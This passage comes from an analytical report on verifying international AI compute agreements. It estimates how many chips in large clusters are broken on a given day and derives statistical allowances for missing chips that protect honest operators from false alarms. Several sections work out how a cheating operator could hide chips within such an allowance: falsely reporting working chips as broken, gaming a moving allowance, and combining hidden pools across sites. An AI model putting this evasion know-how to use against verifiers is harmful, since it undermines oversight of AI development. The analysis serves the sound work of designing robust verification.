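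Working chips can also be absent because of maintenance. According to *TrainMover* (2024), new training hardware needs frequent maintenance, including driver updates and urgent security patches. One hour of downtime per server each month would add 0.14 percentage points to the average absence rate. The operator can announce this work in advance and spread it out. Updating every server on the same night would be a problem if the attestation round took place then, or if the verifier did not yet have reference values for the new firmware.

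Spare servers could matter even more. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model trained on 480 GPUs. Its cluster had hardware problems almost every week and kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use. Lablup's cluster had three spares out of 63. If those spares were on the roster but switched off, 5 to 6% of the chips would be absent before anything had failed. Large clusters need proportionally fewer spares. ByteDance keeps four for a job on 1,024 servers, in a low-power sleep mode, and the operator might have to wake them for each round. This is easy to solve, but the two sides have to agree on a solution beforehand.

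On some days almost everything is down. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or one every three to four months. Three came from network problems, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from a GPU fault, so the 99.5% availability figure does not reflect them. A round during such an outage would fail under any allowance small enough to be useful.

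Finally, attestation can fail on a working chip, as in the earlier example of outdated drivers. The studies above measured failed jobs, GPU errors and lost server time, but not how often working chips fail attestation.

### A range for the absence rate

The ByteDance eviction rate is probably the best starting point, because it measures how often servers left a job. At 1.3 to 2.2 evictions per 1,000 server-days, and with repairs of three to five days, 0.4 to 1.1% of servers would be out at a typical moment. The real share of absent chips could be lower, because some evicted servers were healthy and others may have stayed switched on, or higher, because maintenance and attestation faults add to the absences.

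Other calculations give similar numbers. Delta's recorded downtime comes to 0.13%, and most of its recoveries were quick reboots. For Llama 3, the estimate is 0.1 to 0.2% if each hardware fault removes one chip and 0.9 to 1.5% if each removes a server.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 0.1 to 1.5% of the roster is absent on an ordinary day, or 100 to 1,500 chips out of 100,000. The 400 chips in the running example are somewhat below the middle of this range. The range assumes that spares are awake or listed separately, that there is no site-wide outage, and that a fault in one chip does not take down a whole rack. The share of absent chips can be higher in bad months. At the worst 30-day failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster, 1.7% of servers would be out even if every repair took only a day.

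The evidence for this range is weak. The failure rates are measured, but they mostly describe interrupted jobs, and the upper half of the range depends on repair times that one group of researchers assumed for a simulation. The clusters had at most about 16,000 GPUs in use, a sixth as many as in the running example. The formula does not depend on cluster size, but a site with six times as many chips needs six times as many repairs a day. If technicians or spare parts run short, R and the absence rate both rise.

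## What allowance keeps an honest operator from failing?

The allowance A for missing chips serves the same purpose as the acceptance number in acceptance sampling, a method used in factories. A buyer who receives 10,000 parts expects some to be defective. The buyer tests n of them, accepts the lot if at most c (the acceptance number) are defective, and otherwise sends the whole lot back.

The page *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines producer's risk as the chance that the buyer rejects a lot of acceptable quality, and consumer's risk as the chance that the buyer accepts a lot of unacceptable quality. In a round of attestation, producer's risk is the chance of a false alarm, and consumer's risk is the chance of missing a violation. The two sides first have to agree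 on what "acceptable" and "unacceptable" mean. For a cluster, "acceptable" would be an honest operator with the usual number of broken chips, and "unacceptable" would be the smallest diversion that the verifier insists on catching.

An operating characteristic curve shows both the producer's and the buyer's risks by plotting the chance of acceptance against the share of defective parts. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan in which the buyer tests 52 parts and tolerates up to three bad ones. The buyer accepts the lot 99.8% of the time if 1% of its parts are defective, 74% of the time if 5% are, and 22% of the time if 10% are. Tolerating more bad parts raises the whole curve, which helps the producer and hurts the buyer. Testing more parts makes the curve steeper, which can help both.

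A cluster's verifier already queries every chip on the roster, so it can't test more of them. The only source of chance is the number of chips that are broken that day.

### The limit when chips fail independently

Take an absence rate u of 1%, which is towards the upper end of the 0.1 to 1.5% estimated above. If each of the n chips is absent with probability u, independently of the others, the number absent follows a binomial distribution. Its average is nu and its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(nu(1 − u)). For a large cluster this distribution is close to a normal bell curve, so the allowance should be about

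A = nu + z√(nu(1 − u)).

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the allowance. The acceptable producer's risk determines z, which is 3.09 for one false alarm in 1,000 rounds.

With 100,000 chips, an average of 1,000 are absent, with a standard deviation of about 31.5. The allowance is then 1,000 + 3.09 × 31.5, or about 1,097 chips, which is less than 10% above the average. The verifier could therefore set the reporting threshold at 98.9%.

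### Chips that fail together

This result is too optimistic because faults often affect several chips at once. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the failure times of more than 30,000 GPUs in the supercomputer Titan. Its model allows failures to be correlated by location, because earlier analysis had suggested that a GPU's position in the machine affected when it failed. On the Delta supercomputer, Cui and colleagues counted nearly 3,000 errors on the links between GPUs. About one in seven affected at least two GPUs in the same server, and 35 affected all eight.

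A failure domain is a set of chips that go absent together. Its size depends on the hardware and on which part breaks. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes a 72-GPU rack as 18 trays of four GPUs. Google puts 64 of its own accelerators, called TPUs, in a rack, with one host processor for every four. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) call the host the primary availability challenge for these machines, which suggests that four chips often go absent together.

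Suppose that chips go absent only in whole domains of m chips, and that the domains fail independently. There are n/m domains, so the number of absent domains has an average of (n/m)u and a standard deviation of √((n/m)u(1 − u)). Multiplying both by m converts them back to chips. The average is still nu, but the standard deviation has grown by a factor of √m, so

A = nu + z√(m × nu(1 − u)).

The table applies this to the running example, again for one false alarm in 1,000 rounds.

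| Chips that go absent together (m) | Example | Standard deviation | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One GPU | 31 | 1,097 |
| 4 | One tray of a 72-GPU rack, or one TPU host | 63 | 1,194 |
| 8 | One H100 server | 89 | 1,275 |
| 64 | One TPU rack | 252 | 1,778 |
| 72 | One 72-GPU rack | 267 | 1,825 |

The bell curve slightly underestimates how often many chips are absent when domains are big. If each rack fails as a unit, only about 14 of the 1,389 racks are absent on an average day, and the curve is less accurate for such small numbers. With an allowance of 1,825 chips, an exact binomial calculation puts the chance of a false alarm at about 1 in 450. To get below 1 in 1,000, the verifier would have to tolerate 27 absent racks, or 1,944 chips.

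Real clusters have a mixture of small and large faults. For a low absence rate, the formula still works if m is the average domain size, weighted by the number of chips absent in each type of fault. If 90% of absent chips are in broken eight-chip servers and 10% are in 72-chip racks that are completely down, m is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 72 = 14.4, and the allowance is about 1,370. The racks contribute half of the variance in this case.

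The larger allowance increases the consumer's risk, which the verifier bears. Suppose the operator has diverted 200 chips, and the average number of broken chips is the same whether chips fail independently or whole racks fail together. With independent failures and an allowance of 1,097, a round passes about once in 2,000 attempts. With whole-rack failures and an allowance of 1,825, it passes 99% of the time, and would still pass 89% of the time if the operator had diverted 500 chips.

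### False alarms per year

A false alarm risk of one in 1,000 applies to every round, so daily rounds would produce a false alarm about once every three years, and hourly rounds nearly nine a year. The table shows how the allowance changes with the risk. It uses the bell-curve formula, which gives somewhat too low an allowance for whole-rack failures.

| False alarms per round | Per year, daily rounds | Per year, hourly rounds | Allowance, independent failures | Allowance, whole-rack failures |
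|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.7 | 88 | 1,073 | 1,621 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 1,097 | 1,825 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1,117 | 1,993 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 1,134 | 2,139 |

According to NIST, typical values for producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good lot, range from 20% down to 1%. That may suit a factory, where a wrong rejection costs some money and causes a dispute, but it is far too high for a treaty with daily rounds. Lowering the risk takes only a small increase in the allowance. Each tenfold cut in false alarms requires allowing about 20 more missing chips if failures are independent, and 150 to 200 more if whole racks fail at once.

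The verifier should also count false alarms across all sites. If an agreement covers 50 clusters of this kind, daily rounds that each carry a one in 1,000 risk of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year across the 50 clusters.

Hourly rounds are less alarming than the table suggests. A chip that waits four days for a repair misses 96 hourly rounds in a row, so one unlucky day can cause a long run of failed rounds. The nine false alarms a year would probably come in a few such runs, and each run could sensibly be treated as one incident. For the same reason, hourly rounds give the verifier much less than 24 times as much new information about broken chips as daily rounds do.

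### When the absence rate itself changes

All these figures assume that both sides know u and that it stays the same. Neither is likely, and an error in u matters more than anything discussed so far. If the allowance is 1,097 and u is actually 1.1% instead of 1%, an average of 1,100 accelerators will be absent, and the chance that a round fails rises from one in 1,000 to more than half.

Suppose a faulty driver doubles the absence rate for a month, so that about 2,000 chips are absent on an average day. With an allowance of 1,097, an honest operator would fail every round. With the allowance for whole-rack failures, 1,825, the operator would still fail about two thirds of the time.

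Doubling is not an extreme assumption. As mentioned above, the 30-day failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. More recent figures from Meta suggest that even a careful operator would struggle to predict its own rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it reports a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 6.4 per 1,000 server-days, almost three times the rate in the smaller job. The paper does not explain the difference, and the two figures may not count the same events. But an operator that had set its allowance by scaling up the first figure could have set it far too low.

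The causes change as well. In the same 32,000-GPU job, faults in devices on the servers' internal connections grew from a negligible share of interruptions in an earlier version to 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a similar case outside the GPU, in network cards that a large data-centre operator designed in-house. Two known problems, a bug in how servers start up over the network and a poor match with the rack switches, caused about 60% of the cards' repairs. Engineers found and fixed both within six to ten weeks, which is a long time for a rule with daily rounds.

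GPUs that share a bug can also form a failure domain, even if they don't share a rack or power supply. Google Cloud's *Known issues* warns of firmware faults in NVIDIA's B200 GPUs that can interrupt work once a machine has been running for more than 65 days. Google recommends resetting the GPUs at least every 60 days. If an operator started 10,000 of these chips on the same morning and never reset them, they would all pass 65 days together. Not all of them would necessarily stop reporting, but the assumption that racks fail independently would no longer hold.

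Quality engineers call the general problem overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than the binomial formula predicts. Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* describes charts whose calculated limits "hug" the average while the data points scatter widely. This happens most often with very large groups, because random variation is then so small relative to the size of the group that ordinary changes in the underlying rate far exceed it.

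If σ is the standard deviation of the absence rate from one day to another, the allowance becomes approximately

A = nu + z√(m × nu(1 − u) + n²σ²).

Suppose σ is 0.2 percentage points, so that the rate is usually between 0.8 and 1.2%. In the running example, nσ is then 200 chips. The allowance rises from 1,097 to about 1,630 chips if chips fail independently, and from 1,825 to about 2,030 if they fail by whole racks. If σ is 0.5 points, the allowances are about 2,550 and 2,750. At that level, the way chips fail makes little difference to the allowance, because most of it covers changes in u.

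Laney's remedy is to measure the variation instead of assuming it. The method divides the average difference between consecutive counts by 1.128 to get a standard deviation. If the number of absent chips changes by an average of 120 from one day to the next, the standard deviation is about 106, and the allowance for an average of 1,000 absent chips is about 1,330.

Laney's method would underestimate how much a cluster's daily counts vary. It relies on the changes from one day to the next, which works when each day's count is independent. But a chip that needs four days to repair appears in four daily counts, so three quarters of the chips absent today were already absent yesterday, and the daily changes stay small. Under these assumptions, the method would find only half of the true standard deviation. The verifier would do better to use the spread of the daily counts over several months,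 including at least one bad month.

### Coping with a bad month

The simplest remedy is a wider fixed allowance, which is easy to write into an agreement and needs no further data. To keep an honest operator's risk of failing at one in 1,000 even when the absence rate has doubled to 2%, the verifier would need to allow about 2,140 absences if failures are independent and 3,160 if racks fail whole. But the verifier would have to accept this allowance all year to protect the operator during a few bad weeks. In an ordinary month, when about 1,000 chips are absent, it leaves a usable margin of more than 1,100 chips in the first case and 2,100 in the second.

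An allowance tied to a recent average reduces that drawback. Suppose it equals the average number absent over the previous 30 days plus 825, the margin for whole-rack failures. When the driver fault raises absences from 1,000 to 2,000, the average rises by about 33 chips a day. If absences stayed at 2,000, the operator would fail for the first six days and pass after that. With the smaller margin of 97, the operator would fail for four weeks, by which time the fault might be gone. A seven-day average adjusts faster, and with the larger margin the operator would fail for only the first two days.

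Neither version prevents the first few false alarms, and the allowance stays high for a while after the fault is fixed. The operator could also deliberately keep chips absent to raise the average, and with it the allowance. A fixed ceiling would limit this but bring back the false alarms in the worst months.

An operator can declare predictable outages by telling the verifier which chips will be down and when they will be back, and the verifier leaves them out of the count until then. This would suit the 60-day resets that Google recommends. Spread evenly, the resets would affect about 208 of the 12,500 servers each day, or 1,667 chips. A reset is normally brief, so most of these chips could still answer during a long round. Without a schedule, the operator might reset everything in one night and fail.

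Operators can't announce every outage well in advance. Cui and colleagues cite urgent security updates to GPU drivers as one reason to restart an entire system, and such an update may leave only hours to warn anyone. Of Delta's eight system-wide outages, only the two for maintenance were clearly ones that staff could announce ahead of time. The rule would have to accept late declarations for the rest, or an honest operator would fail whenever a storm hit the power supply. But a declaration only moves a chip to a different list without showing where the chip is, so the agreement needs to limit how many chips can be on that list and for how long.

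A make-up round gives the operator a second chance within hours. It closely resembles the double sampling plan used in acceptance sampling, in which the first test can lead the buyer to accept, reject or make no decision. If there is no decision, the buyer takes a second sample and decides on the combined results. A verifier could pass any round with up to 1,275 absences, fail any with more than 3,000, and repeat the round six hours later if the number is in between. A chip would count as absent only if it missed both rounds.

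This works well for brief faults that affect many chips. If a tripped circuit breaker takes out ten racks on an average day, about 1,720 chips are absent and the first round is inconclusive. Once the power is back, only about 1,000 are absent and the second round passes. The verifier can then keep the allowance for eight-chip servers, without adding hundreds of chips to cover rare power faults. Some software problems would clear up in the same way. Salpekar and colleagues found that faults in the servers' operating system were typically transient, and that rebooting fixed them.

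In the simulation by Arfeen and colleagues, 78% of failures were hardware faults that took days to repair, so software faults, which took hours, account for only about 1% of the chips absent at a typical moment. If repairs take four days, 94% of the chips that missed the first round will still be out six hours later. Because mostly the same chips are absent in both rounds, the second round doesn't cut the risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million, as an independent try would. Six hours also isn't always enough for a restart, which could take up to 48 hours on Delta.

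Make-up rounds would not help with the driver fault that lasts a month. For that case, the operator needs either a moving allowance or a way to show the verifier that the extra 1,000 chips are really broken.

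## How much could a violator do with the chips an allowance leaves out?

The allowances that protect an honest operator of 100,000 chips range from about 1,100 to more than 3,000. A violator can use only the part of an allowance that broken chips don't fill, which is 97 chips if the allowance is 1,097 and 1,000 chips are broken.

### Why the verifier should count the whole allowance

The verifier can't rely on the margin being that small, because it can count the absent chips but has to take the operator's word for how many are broken. An operator can maintain its chips better than it admits. At the failure rates in the studies above, a cluster where every repair took an hour would have fewer than 30 of its 100,000 chips out at a typical moment. If the operator had claimed that repairs take several days and obtained an allowance of 1,097 on that basis, the margin would be almost 1,070. The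 operator could then report that many working chips as broken, and the verifier would see the same count as in an honest cluster with slow repairs.

The cautious assumption is therefore that the margin equals the whole allowance. This somewhat overstates the margin, because some chips always break, and a violator who used all the rest of the allowance would fail the round the first time more chips than usual were broken. Suppose the allowance is 1,825, racks fail as a unit, and only 200 chips are broken on average. To keep the risk of failing below one in 1,000, the violator would have to leave about 650 of the allowance for real faults, and so could divert nearly 1,200 chips. The verifier can't safely assume this lower figure, though, because it doesn't know that the true average is 200.

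Under the approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator would have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. If a chip never reports, all of its hours are unverified.

### From chips to training computation

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a realistic figure is about 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one H100 performs

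10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²² operations a year.

A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 790 chip-years, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 7,900. A 1% allowance on 100,000 chips could leave a violator with 1,000 H100s, which would reach 10²⁵ in nine and a half months and 10²⁶ in 7.9 years. By the same arithmetic, the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier, on 16,384 H100s, come to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the 1,000 chips almost two and a half years.

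Newer chips are faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each on average. Epoch AI's figures for NVIDIA's B200 imply about the same ratio. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 320 chip-years.

The table shows how long it would take to perform 10²⁵ operations with every chip in the allowance. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take ten times as long.

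| Allowance and chip | Roster of 10,000 | Roster of 100,000 | Roster of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, H100 | 79 years (10 chips) | 7.9 years (100 chips) | 9.5 months (1,000 chips) |
| 1%, H100 | 7.9 years (100 chips) | 9.5 months (1,000 chips) | 29 days (10,000 chips) |
| 5%, H100 | 19 months (500 chips) | 58 days (5,000 chips) | 6 days (50,000 chips) |
| 1%, typical 2026 accelerator | 3.2 years (100 chips) | 3.8 months (1,000 chips) | 12 days (10,000 chips) |

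These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If poor connections cut the chips' efficiency to 20%, all of them double. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in that format might need only half as long. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, and the ratio may differ somewhat for 16-bit training.

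### Which amounts matter now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law forbids larger training runs, so a treaty could set its limit elsewhere, but these are the amounts that lawmakers have so far considered worth watching.

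Both amounts still seem significant, judging by recent models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes the reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

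In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions that took more compute. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. The inputs are guesses, but the result is a useful upper figure. A violator with 1,000 H100s would be far from reaching it, while one with 10,000 newer chips could reach it in about four months.

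Lawmakers may move the thresholds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. In Europe, the pressure seems to be toward a higher threshold. Bertuzzi wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that dozens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that experts and governments had urged an update. Under the Act, the European Commission must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the version in force in July still had 10²⁵.

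When setting an allowance for missing chips, the choice between the two thresholds matters more than the difference between chip models. In the running example, with a 1% allowance, the verifier would have years to notice a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, but less than a year for one of 10²⁵. With the allowance of 1,825 chips for whole-rack failures, a run of 10²⁵ would take just over five months.

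### Why a fixed allowance becomes more permissive

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply training computation by the gain in efficiency and call the result "effective compute". If methods become three times as efficient in a year, 1,000 hidden chips can do what would have taken 3,000 a year earlier.

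Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient differ widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher range measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of capability, which is the relevant measure for a violator who wants to catch up in secret. However, that range covers only two years and depends on which models are included in the trend line.

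The next table takes a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows how long 1,000 H100s would need to match it.

| Efficiency gain per year | With today's methods | With methods one year from now | With methods two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 7.9 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 16-fold | 7.9 years | 6 months | 11 days |

A violator would have little reason to start an eight-year run. If the time needed for the same run falls sixfold each year, someone who waited a year and then trained for 16 months would finish more than five years sooner. The verifier can mostly ignore runs that would take many years, provided that it recalculates every year how long they would take.

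It could also shrink the allowance to cancel the effect, but that would offset about a year of progress at best. At sixfold progress a year, the allowance would have to fall from 1,000 chips to 167 after one year and 28 after two. Between 100 and 1,500 chips out of 100,000 are probably broken on an ordinary day, so almost every honest operator would fail by the second year.

All this assumes that the danger lies in a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help someone build a biological weapon. But two states may worry mainly about falling behind each other. In that case, the danger depends on how many chips are hidden relative to the number declared. Hidden and declared chips benefit from the same improvements, so 1% of the chips remains about 1% of the effective compute.

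A violator also needs access to the better methods. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would publish advances in algorithms on the reasoning that the verifier would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if the chips missing from a monitored cluster are themselves enough to exploit the advances. If developers keep their methods secret, a violator has to discover or steal them, which could take years. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so secrecy may become a weaker protection too.

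### In the rack, somewhere else, or spread over several sites

The tables treat the missing chips as one efficient cluster. Whether a violator could assemble one depends on where the chips are.

A chip that is still in its rack is the easiest to use, since it already has power, cooling and a fast network. The operator can also let it report again when real faults threaten to fill the allowance, so the number of chips left out can stay close to the full allowance. The main sign of misuse is electricity use, because a rack listed as dead should draw almost no power. Baker and colleagues include power meters among the devices that could check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. A single meter for the whole site would be poor at detecting the missing chips, because ordinary changes in demand could easily hide 1% of the load. Meters on individual racks would show the discrepancy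 much more clearly.

Restricting the network would also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. The report's example is a group of 128 chips, which, if they were H100s, would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations on their own. Inspectors would have to confirm that the restriction also applies to chips that don't report.

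A site's meters and inspectors can't monitor chips that have left it. Those chips need another building, but not a very large one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need up to 0.7 megawatts, or perhaps 1.5 megawatts with cooling and the rest of the servers. Many commercial data centres could supply that. Power is a more serious obstacle for 50,000 chips, which would need about 75 megawatts. Moving chips out also requires drivers, technicians and somebody to falsify the repair records, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

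Smuggling indicates roughly how many chips can disappear in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on reported cases of diversion and the other on the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles. The largest source of uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. For the estimate based on reported cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, but considered anything from 10 to 80% plausible.

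The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100 equivalents. A 1% allowance on all of them would leave 220,000 uncounted, a third of the smuggled amount. Chips that were never on a roster could therefore be a bigger problem than those an allowance leaves out.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. On a roster, though, a gap of 50,000 would be an absence rate of 37%, and the round would fail under any allowance considered here. Smaller deals could fit inside an allowance. A 1% allowance would leave out 1,000 chips, an ordinary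 quantity for this market. One seller in China described a single order of 2,000 chips, and another said that companies bought 200 or 300 at a time.

A violator that controls several clusters could combine the missing chips from each. Ten sites with 1,000 missing chips each would provide 10,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in nine and a half months on H100s. If the chips stay at their sites, they have to exchange training data over long-distance links, which are much slower than the network inside a cluster, but this may not prevent a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could let several groups of about 5,000 chips carry out one large run together, and predicts that violators would choose this method if an agreement prohibits large runs. If the slow links halved the chips' efficiency, the ten sites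 would reach 10²⁶ operations in 19 months on H100s, or in less than eight months on typical 2026 accelerators.

Secrecy may be harder to maintain than the network. Each additional site adds technicians who know that the "broken" chips work and engineers who see unexplained traffic leaving the building. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say that how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A company with ten sites in several countries would have trouble keeping everyone quiet. A state that picks its own staff and punishes leaks would find it easier, and could also move the chips to one place to avoid the long-distance links.

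### When small hidden pools may not matter

If the rule covers only the largest runs, a verifier could reasonably tolerate hidden pools of this size. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking for forbidden training runs by inspecting a random sample of chips. The paper accepts that this scheme can't detect runs small enough to fit on the unmonitored chips, but suggests that the most advanced models will probably need far more chips than those. For example, under a ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 H100s would need 79 years to break the rule, and 10,000 would need almost eight years.

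Better algorithms don't shorten these times, because the limit is a number of operations rather than a level of capability. They do make the limit less useful, since a run just below it produces a better model each year. The parties would then have reason to lower it, as Anthropic has recommended for domestic law. If they cut it tenfold, a hidden pool could break it in a tenth of the time. They could also base the limit partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan discusses this proposal, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As algorithms improved, a fixed number of hidden chips would come closer to breaking such a limit every year.

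Some rules can tolerate much larger errors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use their GPU-hours and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of GPU-hours it spends on capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. That error would hardly obscure so large a cut. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, however, 6% of the GPU-hours equals the output of 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in seven weeks.

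Work that doesn't need a large training run is a more serious problem for this argument. Shavit acknowledges that people can do substantial harm by training small models or adapting existing large ones, and that a violator can copy a finished model undetected. Running a finished model requires far less communication between chips than training one, so even scattered chips are useful for it. Lawmakers are already considering rules that limit more than the size of a run. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations California published in November, which would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A developer can do part of that research in many small experiments, so a verifier of such a cap could not assume that 1,000 hidden chips are harmless just because they would need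 eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

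## Should the permitted fraction shrink as clusters grow?

A thousand hidden chips are equally useful to a violator whether they came from a cluster of 10,000 or one of a million. If the verifier wants to limit the number of hidden chips, the permitted fraction has to shrink as clusters grow. But the number of broken chips grows with the cluster, so an honest operator of a large cluster needs to be allowed more missing chips.

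### Four ways to set the allowance

An agreement could allow the same fraction of every roster to be absent, or the same number of chips at every site. It could also use a statistical limit, which is the expected number of absences plus a margin for chance, as derived earlier, or the smaller of that limit and a fixed number.

The table compares these rules for an absence rate of 1%, assuming that chips fail independently. The statistical limit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm in each round. Its values in the first two rows come from exact binomial calculations, and the rest come from the bell-curve formula.

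| Chips on roster | Absent on average | Fixed fraction (1.5%) | Fixed number | Statistical limit | Smaller of statistical limit and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 (5%) | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 1,000 | 21 (2.1%) | 21 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 | 131 (1.3%) | 131 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,097 (1.1%) | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 10,307 (1.03%) | 1,000 |

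A fixed fraction is the easiest rule to write down, but it is hard on small operators. At 1.5%, an honest operator with 1,000 chips would fail about one round in 21, or 17 a year with daily rounds. One with 100 chips would fail a quarter of the time. An honest operator with 100,000 chips would practically never fail, and on an average day could have 500 more chips missing and still pass. With a million chips, that margin grows to 5,000, so at large sites the rule disadvantages the verifier.

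A fixed cap on missing chips limits how many any one site can hide, but it causes honest operators of large clusters to fail often. With a cap of 1,000, an honest operator with 100,000 chips fails about half of all rounds, because an average of 1,000 of its chips are absent. With 110,000 chips, it fails almost every round. The same cap is too loose for small sites, since an operator with 1,000 chips could remove all of them and still pass.

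The statistical limit gives honest operators the same small risk of a false alarm at every cluster size. The drawback for the verifier is that more than 10,000 chips may be missing from a cluster of a million. The two sides also have to agree on the absence rate, which the operator knows much better than the verifier.

Taking the smaller of two limits fixes the absurd result for small sites by giving them a fair allowance, and it prevents any site from hiding more than 1,000 chips. But an honest operator with 100,000 chips still fails half the time, just as it would under the fixed number.

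### How far the fraction falls

Dividing the statistical limit by the size of the roster gives the permitted fraction:

A / n = u + z√(u(1 − u) / n).

The absence rate u doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. The permitted fraction shrinks only because the margin for chance, as a fraction of the roster, falls by a factor of ten each time the roster grows a hundredfold. For 1,000 chips, the formula allows 19.7 absences, or about 2.0%. That is slightly too low, because an operator allowed 20 absences would fail about one round in 670. The exact calculation gives 21.

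The permitted fraction falls mostly among small clusters. It drops by about 0.8 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, but by less than 0.1 between 100,000 and a million. For the large clusters that an agreement would mainly concern, the statistical limit is therefore nearly a fixed fraction. The number of chips that may be missing still rises, from 21 in a cluster of 1,000 to more than 10,000 in a cluster of a million.

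When chips share faults, the permitted fraction falls more steeply at first as clusters grow. If all eight chips in a server fail together, a cluster of 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, and an exact calculation allows six servers, or 48 chips (4.8% of the roster), to be missing. For 100,000 chips, the allowance is 1,275, or about 1.3%.

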